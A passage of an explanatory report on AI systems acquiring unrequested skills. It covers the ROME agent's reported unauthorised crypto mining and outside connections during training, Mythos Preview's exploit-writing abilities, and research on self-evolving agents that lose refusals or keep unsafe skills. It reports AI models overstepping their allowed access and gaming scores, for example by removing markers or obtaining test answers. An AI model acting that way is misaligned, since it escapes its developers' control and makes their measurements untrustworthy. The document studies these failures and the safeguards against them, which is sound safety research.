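| Seven kinds of tool in Hyperagents | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 11 | 6 |

The three changes to requested skills are checklists for judging papers, documentation of the robot simulator, and rubrics for grading proofs. Most of the unspecified means are better ways to edit and test code. The six general tools are conversation summaries and five tools from Hyperagents: analysis of results, planning, a record of scores, review of past changes, and memory.

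None of the six is dangerous in itself, and the agents used them only to raise their benchmark scores. But a memory and a record of what has worked would be just as useful to an agent with a harmful goal. The transfer to mathematics shows that a meta agent with such tools can work toward a new goal without redesign.

Removing the markers does not fit any of the columns, because it raised the score without improving the skill the score was meant to measure. A developer who looked only at the scores would have ranked that agent first.

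## ROME and Claude Mythos Preview: unrequested skills from ordinary training

Almost every system discussed so far had some freedom to direct its own learning, through an intrinsic reward, an absence of tasks or access to its own code. As far as their developers have disclosed, two recent language models had no such freedom, because people chose their tasks and rewarded success at them. Even so, ROME, a coding agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, reportedly mined cryptocurrency on its developers' servers, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be exceptionally good at breaking into software. If both developers are right about what happened, a system can gain or use unrequested skills without a drive like curiosity.

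### Tracing the firewall alerts

*Let It Flow* (2025), by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes how ROME was trained. The team further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on public code and on records of stronger models at work, including Claude and Qwen3-Coder. They then used reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty. Each task came with a description, a software environment and tests that the agent could not see while it worked.

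ROME was not an especially powerful model. It solved 57.4% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and about 25% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, it had 30 billion parameters and used about 3 billion of them at a time.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong firewall setting or an outside break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs.

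The team then compared the times of the alerts with its records of the training episodes and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one case, it had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba's network. It had also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training. The team writes that none of this was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

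This makes the agent a much more likely source than a wrong firewall setting, but it is weaker evidence that the agent chose to mine. An agent that installed a software package containing a hidden mining program would leave similar traces, because it would have started the installation itself. The training tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, so such a package could have been among them, and the team does not mention ruling this out.

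### "Side effects" and plans

The team describes the behaviour as "instrumental side effects" of an agent using tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous because "instrumental" suggests that the mining served another goal, such as earning money to get more computing power, while a side effect serves no purpose. The team reports no reasoning by the agent about money and no use of the proceeds.

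Press accounts in March 2026 were less cautious. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described an agent that "went rogue" and started a side business. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the story to "convergent instrumental goals", the intermediate goals that safety researchers expect powerful AIs to share whatever their final objectives. Crypto News Australia wrote that ROME's optimisation had identified extra computing power and money as useful for its objectives. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejected the idea that the agent had made a conscious decision, but presented the mining as a way to get a high score.

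The team's paper does not support the idea that ROME mined as part of a plan or to get a high score. Mining took computing power away from training, and it could not make a program pass its tests. ROME differs in this respect from the OpenAI models that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 to get the answers to a test they were taking. A Cambridge researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) points out that those models never deviated from their assigned goal.

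It is also unclear why reinforcement learning would have encouraged mining. The team's starting point was a standard algorithm called REINFORCE, which adjusts the model after each run in proportion to:

R(τ) × ∇ log π(τ)

Here τ is the complete record of a run, R(τ) is its reward, and π(τ) is the probability that the model would produce that run. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to make the run more likely. If an agent mines cryptocurrency and also repairs a program successfully, the update makes both the mining and the repair more likely. But a successful run without mining makes mining less likely, and if mining has no influence on success, the two effects cancel on average. The team's final algorithm gives credit to shorter stretches of a run, but the same argument applies.

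An unrewarded habit can still grow by chance, or survive because training never penalised it. The agent would then have acquired the habit in earlier training or found it while trying things out.

### Gaps in the ROME account

The team says it analysed logs from its entire dataset and sorted the problems into categories. It does not say how many runs involved mining or outside connections, and it has not published the full logs or the tasks the agent was working on at the time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the behaviour was common or happened in a handful of runs out of more than a million.

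The paper does not establish where the skill came from either. ROME's earlier training included system administration tasks based on posts in developer forums, and instructions for mining cryptocurrency and connecting to remote computers are common online. Live Science also suggests that the training data may have contained the idea. The model could therefore probably do both things before reinforcement learning, which may only have changed how often it did them. The team could test this by giving the same tasks to a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning and counting the violations.

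Readers of the paper have questioned whether the agent was ROME. The paper describes the incident in a section about preparing training data, much of which the team collected by letting several other models attempt the tasks. The team then used examples based on the incident in later training. One of those other models may therefore have been responsible. However, the team also refers to its reinforcement learning records and blames reinforcement learning for the behaviour, which suggests that the agent was ROME.

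A later post on X, which some readers took to be Alibaba's reply, describes a model that was assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to investigate. According to the post, this happened inside an isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it. If the post concerns the same incident, the mining was a strange way of doing the assigned task, and the paper was wrong about both the sandbox and the lack of any connection to the task. But the post may describe only one of several incidents. Axios had asked the researchers and Alibaba for comment and received no immediate response.

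ROME is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent can take unauthorised actions during ordinary training, but poor evidence that it learned a new skill. In response, the team built practice tasks that contained security traps and added them to the training, along with examples of safe solutions.

### What Mythos Preview could do

The Mythos Preview case concerns capability more than propensity. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software before other models reached a similar level.

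*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic of the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and to develop exploits, which turn those flaws into actual access or control. The testers typically put the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code, and asked it to find a security vulnerability. Everything the model did in these tests was therefore requested, and only the growth of its skill during training may have been unrequested.

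The model found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model cannot remember a flaw that nobody has described, so it must have discovered these itself. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when they wrote, so they withheld the details, and readers could not check most of the results. They had professional security contractors review 198 of the reports, and the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

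A month earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A follow-up, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), compared the two models on new benchmarks from university researchers. The table combines results from both reports.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
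| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Programs fully taken over, in a search of about 1,000 open-source projects | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: 898 known flaws, two hours for each | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: known flaws in a browser component that led to full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

ExploitGym also recorded when a model reached its target through a different flaw from the one in its instructions. With those cases included, Mythos Preview succeeded 226 times and Opus 4.6 36 times. In 69 of its successes, Mythos Preview used a flaw the testers had not assigned, although it was still doing the job they had given it.

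### Independent evidence

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete any puzzle at this level before April 2025.

AISI also tests whether models can complete a whole attack on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete the attack on a second network, which represented an industrial facility. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model had completed both.

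These networks are easier targets than most real ones because no defenders are watching for intruders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

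Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked similar because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

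Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their average for 2025. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, had used several AI tools before they received results from Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

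### Why repair and attack go together

Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made the model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. The two activities share most of their steps.

| Step | Repairing a program | Attacking a program |
|---|---|---|
| Understand it | Work out what the code should do and what it really does | The same |
| Find the fault | Locate the lines that need to change | Locate a weakness |
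| Trigger the fault | Write a test that fails because of it | Find an input that sets it off |
| Learn from attempts | Run the program, read the result and try again | The same |
| Finish | Remove the fault without breaking anything else | Use the fault to gain access that the program should refuse |

ROME's training shows how ordinary the first four steps are. Its developers trained it to find the files responsible for a reported fault, repair them, write tests and revise its work after comments. None of these tasks involves attacking anything, yet a model that masters them has much of what an attacker needs. Developers can't leave these skills out, because a good repair agent needs them too.

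The final step, producing a working exploit, does not automatically follow from general coding skill. Opus 4.6 could find and fix flaws but almost never produced a working exploit by itself. Something had to change between that model and Mythos Preview for this step to become reliable.

A small general improvement may be enough, because the steps of a long attack all have to succeed. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps and the model succeeds at each one with probability p. It completes the whole attack with probability:

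P = p³²

The model finishes about 3% of its attempts at p = 0.90 and about 38% at p = 0.97. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry one that fails, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how a gradual improvement in reasoning and persistence could look like a sudden leap on a test that counts only complete attacks.

Epoch AI attributes part of Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms to its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real. If Anthropic removed the ability to attack, the model would probably become less useful to defenders.

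### The dispute over training

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and describe the capabilities as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

The word "explicitly" allows for training in related skills. For example, a model could practise fixing security flaws as part of its general programming work, without any task that asks for an attack. Carlini and colleagues do not describe the training tasks in enough detail to show how much of this practice the model had.

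Some outside observers doubt that general improvement explains the result. They suspect that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on attack and defence tasks, though they admit they have no inside information. Attacking software suits this kind of training very well, because a program can easily check whether an attack worked and there is a huge amount of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had the necessary environments for training coding agents, and it could have turned its safety tests for hacking into practice tasks. The sceptics also note that the gains were largest in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. In their experience, a spike in one ability usually comes from training aimed at that ability.

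This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a small improvement at each step of a long attack can sharply raise the attack's success rate. The other arguments show that direct training was possible and attractive, but not that it happened.

Later Anthropic models provide better evidence. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the company deliberately left cyber-focused training out of Claude Opus 5, but the model's security skills improved anyway. In one set of tests, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But Opus 5 produced full exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that any such skill in a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

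The ability to find flaws therefore seems to come with general progress, even when a developer tries not to train it. The gap in full exploits is harder to interpret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes it partly to the decision not to train Opus 5 on security tasks. That would fit the sceptics' view, because it implies that Mythos 5 did have such training. However, Mythos 5 also appears to be larger, and size alone might explain why it can carry out longer attacks. A clean test would need two models of the same size that differ only in their security training.

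Anthropic also tried to reduce security skills while training Opus 4.7, saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", according to a statement quoted by ITPro. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview at security tasks, but that comparison does not show how much of the difference came from those efforts.

If the sceptics are right about Mythos Preview, its skill at attacking was within the intended scope, so it is not an example of a capability nobody asked for. Opus 5 would still be an example, because its developer preferred it not to improve at security tasks and gave it no special training for them, yet it finds flaws about as often as the specialist.

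### The strongest models by late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was weaker at developing exploits than the released version of Mythos Preview, but it became the second model to complete AISI's 32-step attack. Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. The result is consistent with general progress producing the skill, but also with both companies training for it.

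AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

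In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 in two forms. The general version, Claude Fable 5, is the same model with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). According to figures collected by Epoch AI, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs on a benchmark of complete simulated attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the next versions, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, had the strongest security skills of any model it had released up to then, and that Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost every test.

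OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved more on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular tested it on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra combined strong security skills like those of Mythos Preview with unauthorised behaviour like that reported in ROME. In September 2026, AISI found that in simulations the model attacked software supply chains, the outside components on which other programs depend, without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. By contrast, when AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, it had explicitly told the model to attack.

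## Self-evolving agents that grow less safe as they learn

ROME and Mythos Preview gained their skills in training that their developers ran, whereas a self-evolving agent keeps updating itself after its tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents also become less safe as they improve themselves. They found safety problems in every kind of self-change they examined, mostly without anyone attacking the agent, and called this misevolution.

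### Four parts that can change

The study divides an agent into its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the sequence of steps that turns a request into an answer. After each task, an update rule changes one or more of these parts:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for the four parts, τ is the record of what the agent did, and r is the feedback, such as a test result or a customer's rating. Designers choose the rule f to improve performance. Safety affects the update only if the feedback measures it.

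The researchers tested systems that had retrained their own models, including Absolute Zero, which practises on programming puzzles it writes itself. Every Absolute Zero model they tested was less safe after training. They repeated the training for 200 steps, measuring safety every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually throughout. The puzzles contained nothing openly harmful. Another system, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising where it had recently failed. It stopped refusing harmful instructions it had refused before, and no longer avoided phishing websites.

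The memory and workflow tests used requests for harmful programs. In the memory test, a coding agent called SE-Agent worked through ordinary programming tasks three times and wrote down strategies, which it could see when it then received the harmful requests. In the workflow test, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming exercises.

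| What changed | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, before | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Memory, after | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Workflow, before | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Workflow, after | 5.6% | 83.1% |

To test tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task might be to unpack an archive into a folder, and the agent could write and save a tool to do it. In the second, the archive might contain a file path crafted to reach a protected system file. On average, eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The paper's introduction gives the figure as over 76%, but only GPT-4o reached 76%, and the lowest rate was 56%.

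Flawed tools caused only about half of these failures. In the other half, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. The main results also don't compare these agents with ones that attempted the second task without a saved tool, so they show that agents often write and use code insecurely, but not that saving tools made the agents less safe.

### Refunds and good ratings

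Memory can also change an agent abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings. The study's example of the danger is an agent that offers refunds to customers who have not asked for one.

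A larger test covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, an agent whose records favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe with the records, and none were unsafe without them. But the researchers wrote these records by hand, so the figure measures how readily models follow a misleading history, not how often such a history would arise in real work.

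### Lost restraint and added ability

Most of these results show a change in propensity. The coding model could already write harmful programs, and the service agent could already issue refunds. What they lost was restraint. The chance that an agent carries out a harmful request depends on both restraint and ability:

P(harm) = P(agent tries) × P(agent succeeds if it tries)

The improved workflow has the model answer three times and then selects one answer, often the most detailed. In one case it selected a more capable answer, choosing a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message pretending to. But such cases seem to have contributed little to the results, because the success rate among requests that the agent did not refuse rose only from 85% to 88%.

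Giving the model three attempts could explain almost all of the lost refusals. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time and each attempt is independent, it refuses three times in a row with probability 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the measured rate of 5.6%. The model may therefore have been as likely as before to refuse on each attempt, while the workflow discarded its refusals.

Absolute Zero provides clearer evidence of both changes together, since the training that made its models less safe also made them better at programming and mathematics. The combination matters because the share of harmful requests an agent carries out is the share it tries multiplied by its success rate. For example, an agent that tries 10% of harmful requests and succeeds at 20% of those carries out 2%. If it tried 40%, it would carry out 8%. If its success rate rose to 60% instead, it would carry out 6%. If both happened,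 it would carry out 24%.

An agent can also store a useful ability and an unsafe habit in the same file. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. A user asks a coding assistant for a script that sends local settings files to a team address, and tells it to save the script as the standard one. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The assistant follows its saved skill and sends that person's settings, which may include passwords, to that outside address. Without the saved skill, it handles the same request safely.

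The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills, all running the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent alternated between malicious tasks and related harmless ones, then received three harmless tasks in a new session with only its skill library carried over. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. In two combinations the researchers studied more closely, the first three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm from 16.0% to 35.3%. The share of useful work completed also rose, from 30.0% to 55.3%, so a developer who measured only usefulness would have seen a large improvement.

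### How harmless experience weakens refusal

In the skill experiments, the harm came mostly from malicious tasks. When the researchers replaced these with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This does not show that harmless experience is safe, because the new session contained only harmless tasks.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, giving harmful requests to agents whose experience was purely harmless. The agents practised browsing websites or doing household tasks in simulation, saved short lessons, and retrieved three of them at each step. All seven models then carried out more harmful requests than before, although their weights had not changed.

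Longer prompts can also make a model behave worse, so the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful browsing requests that succeeded.

| Model | No experience | With lessons from harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
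| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

This is good evidence that the content of the lessons made the agents less safe. Lessons from harmless tasks describe how to get things done, but such tasks give an agent no occasion to learn when to stop. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents even less safe. Safety did not recover with further experience, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

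The researchers also read cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the agent followed a routine, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or used an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire. In the rest, the lessons added an ability, mainly by teaching the agent the correct output format, without which its commands had failed. This second group made up 18% to 39% of the household failures, depending on the model, but at most 17% of the browsing failures.

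### SEABench and the problem of attribution

Language models vary from run to run, so an agent that fails a safety test after learning something may not have failed because of what it learned. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each self-evolving agent with one that could not change itself. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and bank details. The self-evolving agent could change its operating instructions, its memory or its tools, depending on the test. After it had done a series of everyday tasks, the researchers switched off its ability to change and tested whether it would, for example, disclose private information that a recipient did not need.

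The self-evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their partners failed none. This contrast greatly overstates the usual effect, because an automated search had rewritten the tests to find ones that only the self-evolving agent failed. Across all the versions tried during the search, self-evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and their partners failed 833 (24%). That comparison is fairer, but the search was still rewriting tests to find a difference.

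In the selected tests, learning also raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. Agents that changed their tools failed most often, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked to.

The pairing can link a failure to self-evolution as a whole, and a language model then judges whether a particular update contributed. Das and colleagues acknowledge that stronger evidence would require a second agent that differs only in that update. The MIT researchers made this kind of comparison on the island when they deleted a single technique from an agent's notes.

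### Why known failures persist

A failure can persist after it is found. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine keep an archive of earlier versions and their scores. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a high-scoring version becomes unsafe. They had language models repeatedly edit small permission-checking programs to make them run more efficiently.

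In one case, the original program checks for permission before every action. A more efficient version stores the result and checks again only when the user's access token changes. This version passes every test until the service adds permissions that someone else can revoke without changing the token. It then keeps acting for users who have lost their permission, while the original still works correctly.

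The researchers introduced changes of this kind in 48 runs that used archive software from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. In 22 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program until the end because its old score was still the highest, even though the archive also contained a correct program. When the researchers rescored the archives with updated tests, no run selected a program that failed them, although separately designed tests still exposed a few unsafe ones.

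A second cause is the rule a system follows when every proposed repair fails. Many systems keep the current program, even if it has failed too. Returning to the original correct program ends the unsafe behaviour at once, if the original still passes. If no version passes, the system has to pause.

Repairs also worked better when models edited the original program instead of the failed version. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed version, compared with only one after six rounds of editing the original. The advantage varied considerably between models. Systems that fully tested each program before using it, or returned to an older version that passed, ended with correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of testing. These results depend on tests that detect the failure, which is easier for permissions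 than for something like manipulation.

### The capability ratchet

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities, once acquired, are "almost never voluntarily relinquished", and calls this a capability ratchet. Self-evolution selects only for agents that can do more, so a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the library, where the agent can combine it with tools it acquires later.

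Lin and colleagues support this with the design of two popular open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes. Neither lets old memories and skills expire, and neither can revoke a learned capability or return to an earlier version of it, so nothing in these systems forces them to give up a skill. Lin and colleagues did not measure how long agents keep their capabilities.

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on old tasks after they had adapted to new ones, and found evidence that they forget. A customer-service workflow that evolved on complex tasks accumulated so many checks that it began to reject valid actions in simple tasks. A skill library with limited space deleted its least-used entries, so it lost geometry skills as the agent moved on to number theory. Models that retrained themselves on one medical subject after another got worse at the earlier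 subjects.

Yu and colleagues reduced the forgetting by adding a penalty to what the agent tries to minimise:

errors on new tasks + λ × disruption of what old tasks relied on

With λ = 0 the agent learns as usual, and a higher value protects old skills but somewhat reduces new learning. When GPT-5.1 rewrote the workflow, the penalised version completed 52.8% of simple tasks and the ordinary one 41.8%. For skill libraries and retrained models, the penalty added only 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points. These figures suggest that forgetting is often mild, although they measure how much the protection helped, not how much the agents forgot in total.

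Agents do not always accumulate tools. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a self-evolving coding agent almost never wrote tools and improved by adding rules for its own behaviour. When the researchers gave it a tool for finding duplicated code, its score on new problems fell from 11.1% to 9.3% as it evolved. Without the tool, the score rose from 11.1% to 22.2%. The experiment covers only one small model and one programming language, but it shows that an extra tool can hurt performance, in which case selection would favour removing it.

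*Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) studies self-evolving agents through the board game Gomoku. It argues that saved notes, skills or code do not by themselves prove that an agent has gained an ability, because the change also has to appear in the agent's decisions and carry over to later versions.

The ratchet argument therefore holds best for files that nobody deletes, and less well for weights and for libraries with limited space. A forgotten skill can return if the system has kept a copy, as happened when a new arm reused the simulated robot arm's old snapshots. But an archive also preserves safe versions, which the permission-checking systems needed in order to revert.

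Forgetting doesn't reliably make an agent safer either, because it can stop refusing harmful requests while keeping its skills. SEAgent lost its habit of refusing as it learned to use a computer better. A penalty on forgetting might protect such habits, but Yu and colleagues tested only its effect on task performance. If developers apply the penalty to every useful skill, it will also preserve dangerous ones, making it easier for them to accumulate.

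### Attempts to restore safety

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each kind of change. Telling agents to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the share of harmful programming requests they carried out from 20.6% to 13.1%, and the rate of unsafe responses to the misleading histories from 71.8% to 51.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's selection step lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded only from 83.1% to 77.5%. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

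A safety instruction worked better when agents were deciding whether to adopt software from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects, and Qwen3-235B refused them only 7.3% of the time. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69% of the time. The model could evidently recognise many of the dangers but did not look for them unprompted.

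Zhao and colleagues found that adding records of refusals to an agent's memory largely prevented the rise in harmful actions caused by harmless experience. However, the agent also began to refuse harmless requests.

Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve for saved skills. A language model rates each new skill for risk and marks the unsafe passages. A second step may delete or narrow those passages but may not add anything. If a skill later leads to harm, the system counts the harm against that skill and eventually retires it. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on harmless tasks. The table gives results for three harmless tasks in a new session, averaged over two methods of saving skills.

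| Safeguard | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm caused | Useful work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing rule-based tool | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve was best at keeping unsafe skills out of use, but SecureClaw prevented almost as much harm and left the agent more useful. Judging skills by usefulness alone also removed more than half of the harm, so part of the problem was poor skills. SafeEvolve also has a step that retires skills, which shows that designers can build a system that gives up capabilities. Without that step, SafeEvolve retrieved unsafe skills twice as often but completed 60.7% of the useful work instead of 40.7%.

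Das and colleagues tried monitoring the agent instead of changing what it had learned. Their monitor read the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, and looked for risks the model had raised but not resolved. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools. An agent's reasoning about calling a tool can be harmless even when the tool's code is flawed.

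## Measuring what a learning agent can do

The results of testing a language model before release usually stay valid until the next model replaces it, but results for an agent that keeps learning can become outdated within hours. On the simulated island, one agent discovered the mid-jump throw in its fifth hour and another in its twenty-third, although both had the same model and instructions.

A learning agent can change more than its weights, so a test result applies only to the model together with the scaffold it was tested with. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, greatly improved its scores by changing only its scaffold.

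### Why one test is not enough

Repeating a test can catch changes over time, but only in skills that somebody thought to test. Cloos and colleagues noticed the mid-jump throw because one of their four goals, throwing a block onto the Spire from the ground, required it. The other three goals probably would not have revealed it.

Copies of an agent also diverge as they learn. Suppose that a share q of all copies learns a certain skill, and that a developer tests n copies that learned separately. The chance that none of the tested copies has the skill is:

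m = (1 − q)ⁿ

Six of the 13 island agents understood the mid-jump throw, so q is 6/13. A developer who tested one copy would have missed the technique 54% of the time, and one who tested three would have missed it about 16% of the time. The table also covers two harder cases: a test after ten hours, when only three agents had discovered the technique, and a skill that only one copy in 13 learns.

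| Copies that learn the skill | Chance of missing it with 1 copy | With 3 copies | With 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 13 | 54% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 3 in 13 | 77% | 46% | 7% |
| 1 in 13 | 92% | 79% | 45% |

To bring the chance of a miss below 5%, the developer would need five copies in the first case, 12 in the second and 38 in the third.

These figures are rough because they come from only 13 agents. The true share for the mid-jump throw could plausibly be from 23% to 71%, so the chance that three copies miss it could be from 2% to 45%. The formula also assumes that the test always detects a skill the copy has, and that the copies learned independently. Three duplicates of one experienced agent have the same notes, so testing all three adds very little to testing one.

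### Capability profiles

A capability profile gives an agent's level on many kinds of ability, which a tester can compare with the demands of a new task. A list of test scores is a poor basis for predicting how the agent will do on an untested task. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, explain the idea with a high jumper. If an athlete can clear any bar up to two metres, a three-metre bar will be too high, but a record of clearing 85% of all attempts doesn't allow that prediction unless one also knows the heights of the bars.

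*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) profiles 15 language models in four steps.

1. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer.
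2. The model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with those that five people had settled on together.
3. Each of the 15 models answered the questions. For each scale, the researchers kept only the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other, and worked out the success rate at each level.
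4. They fitted a curve to these rates. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

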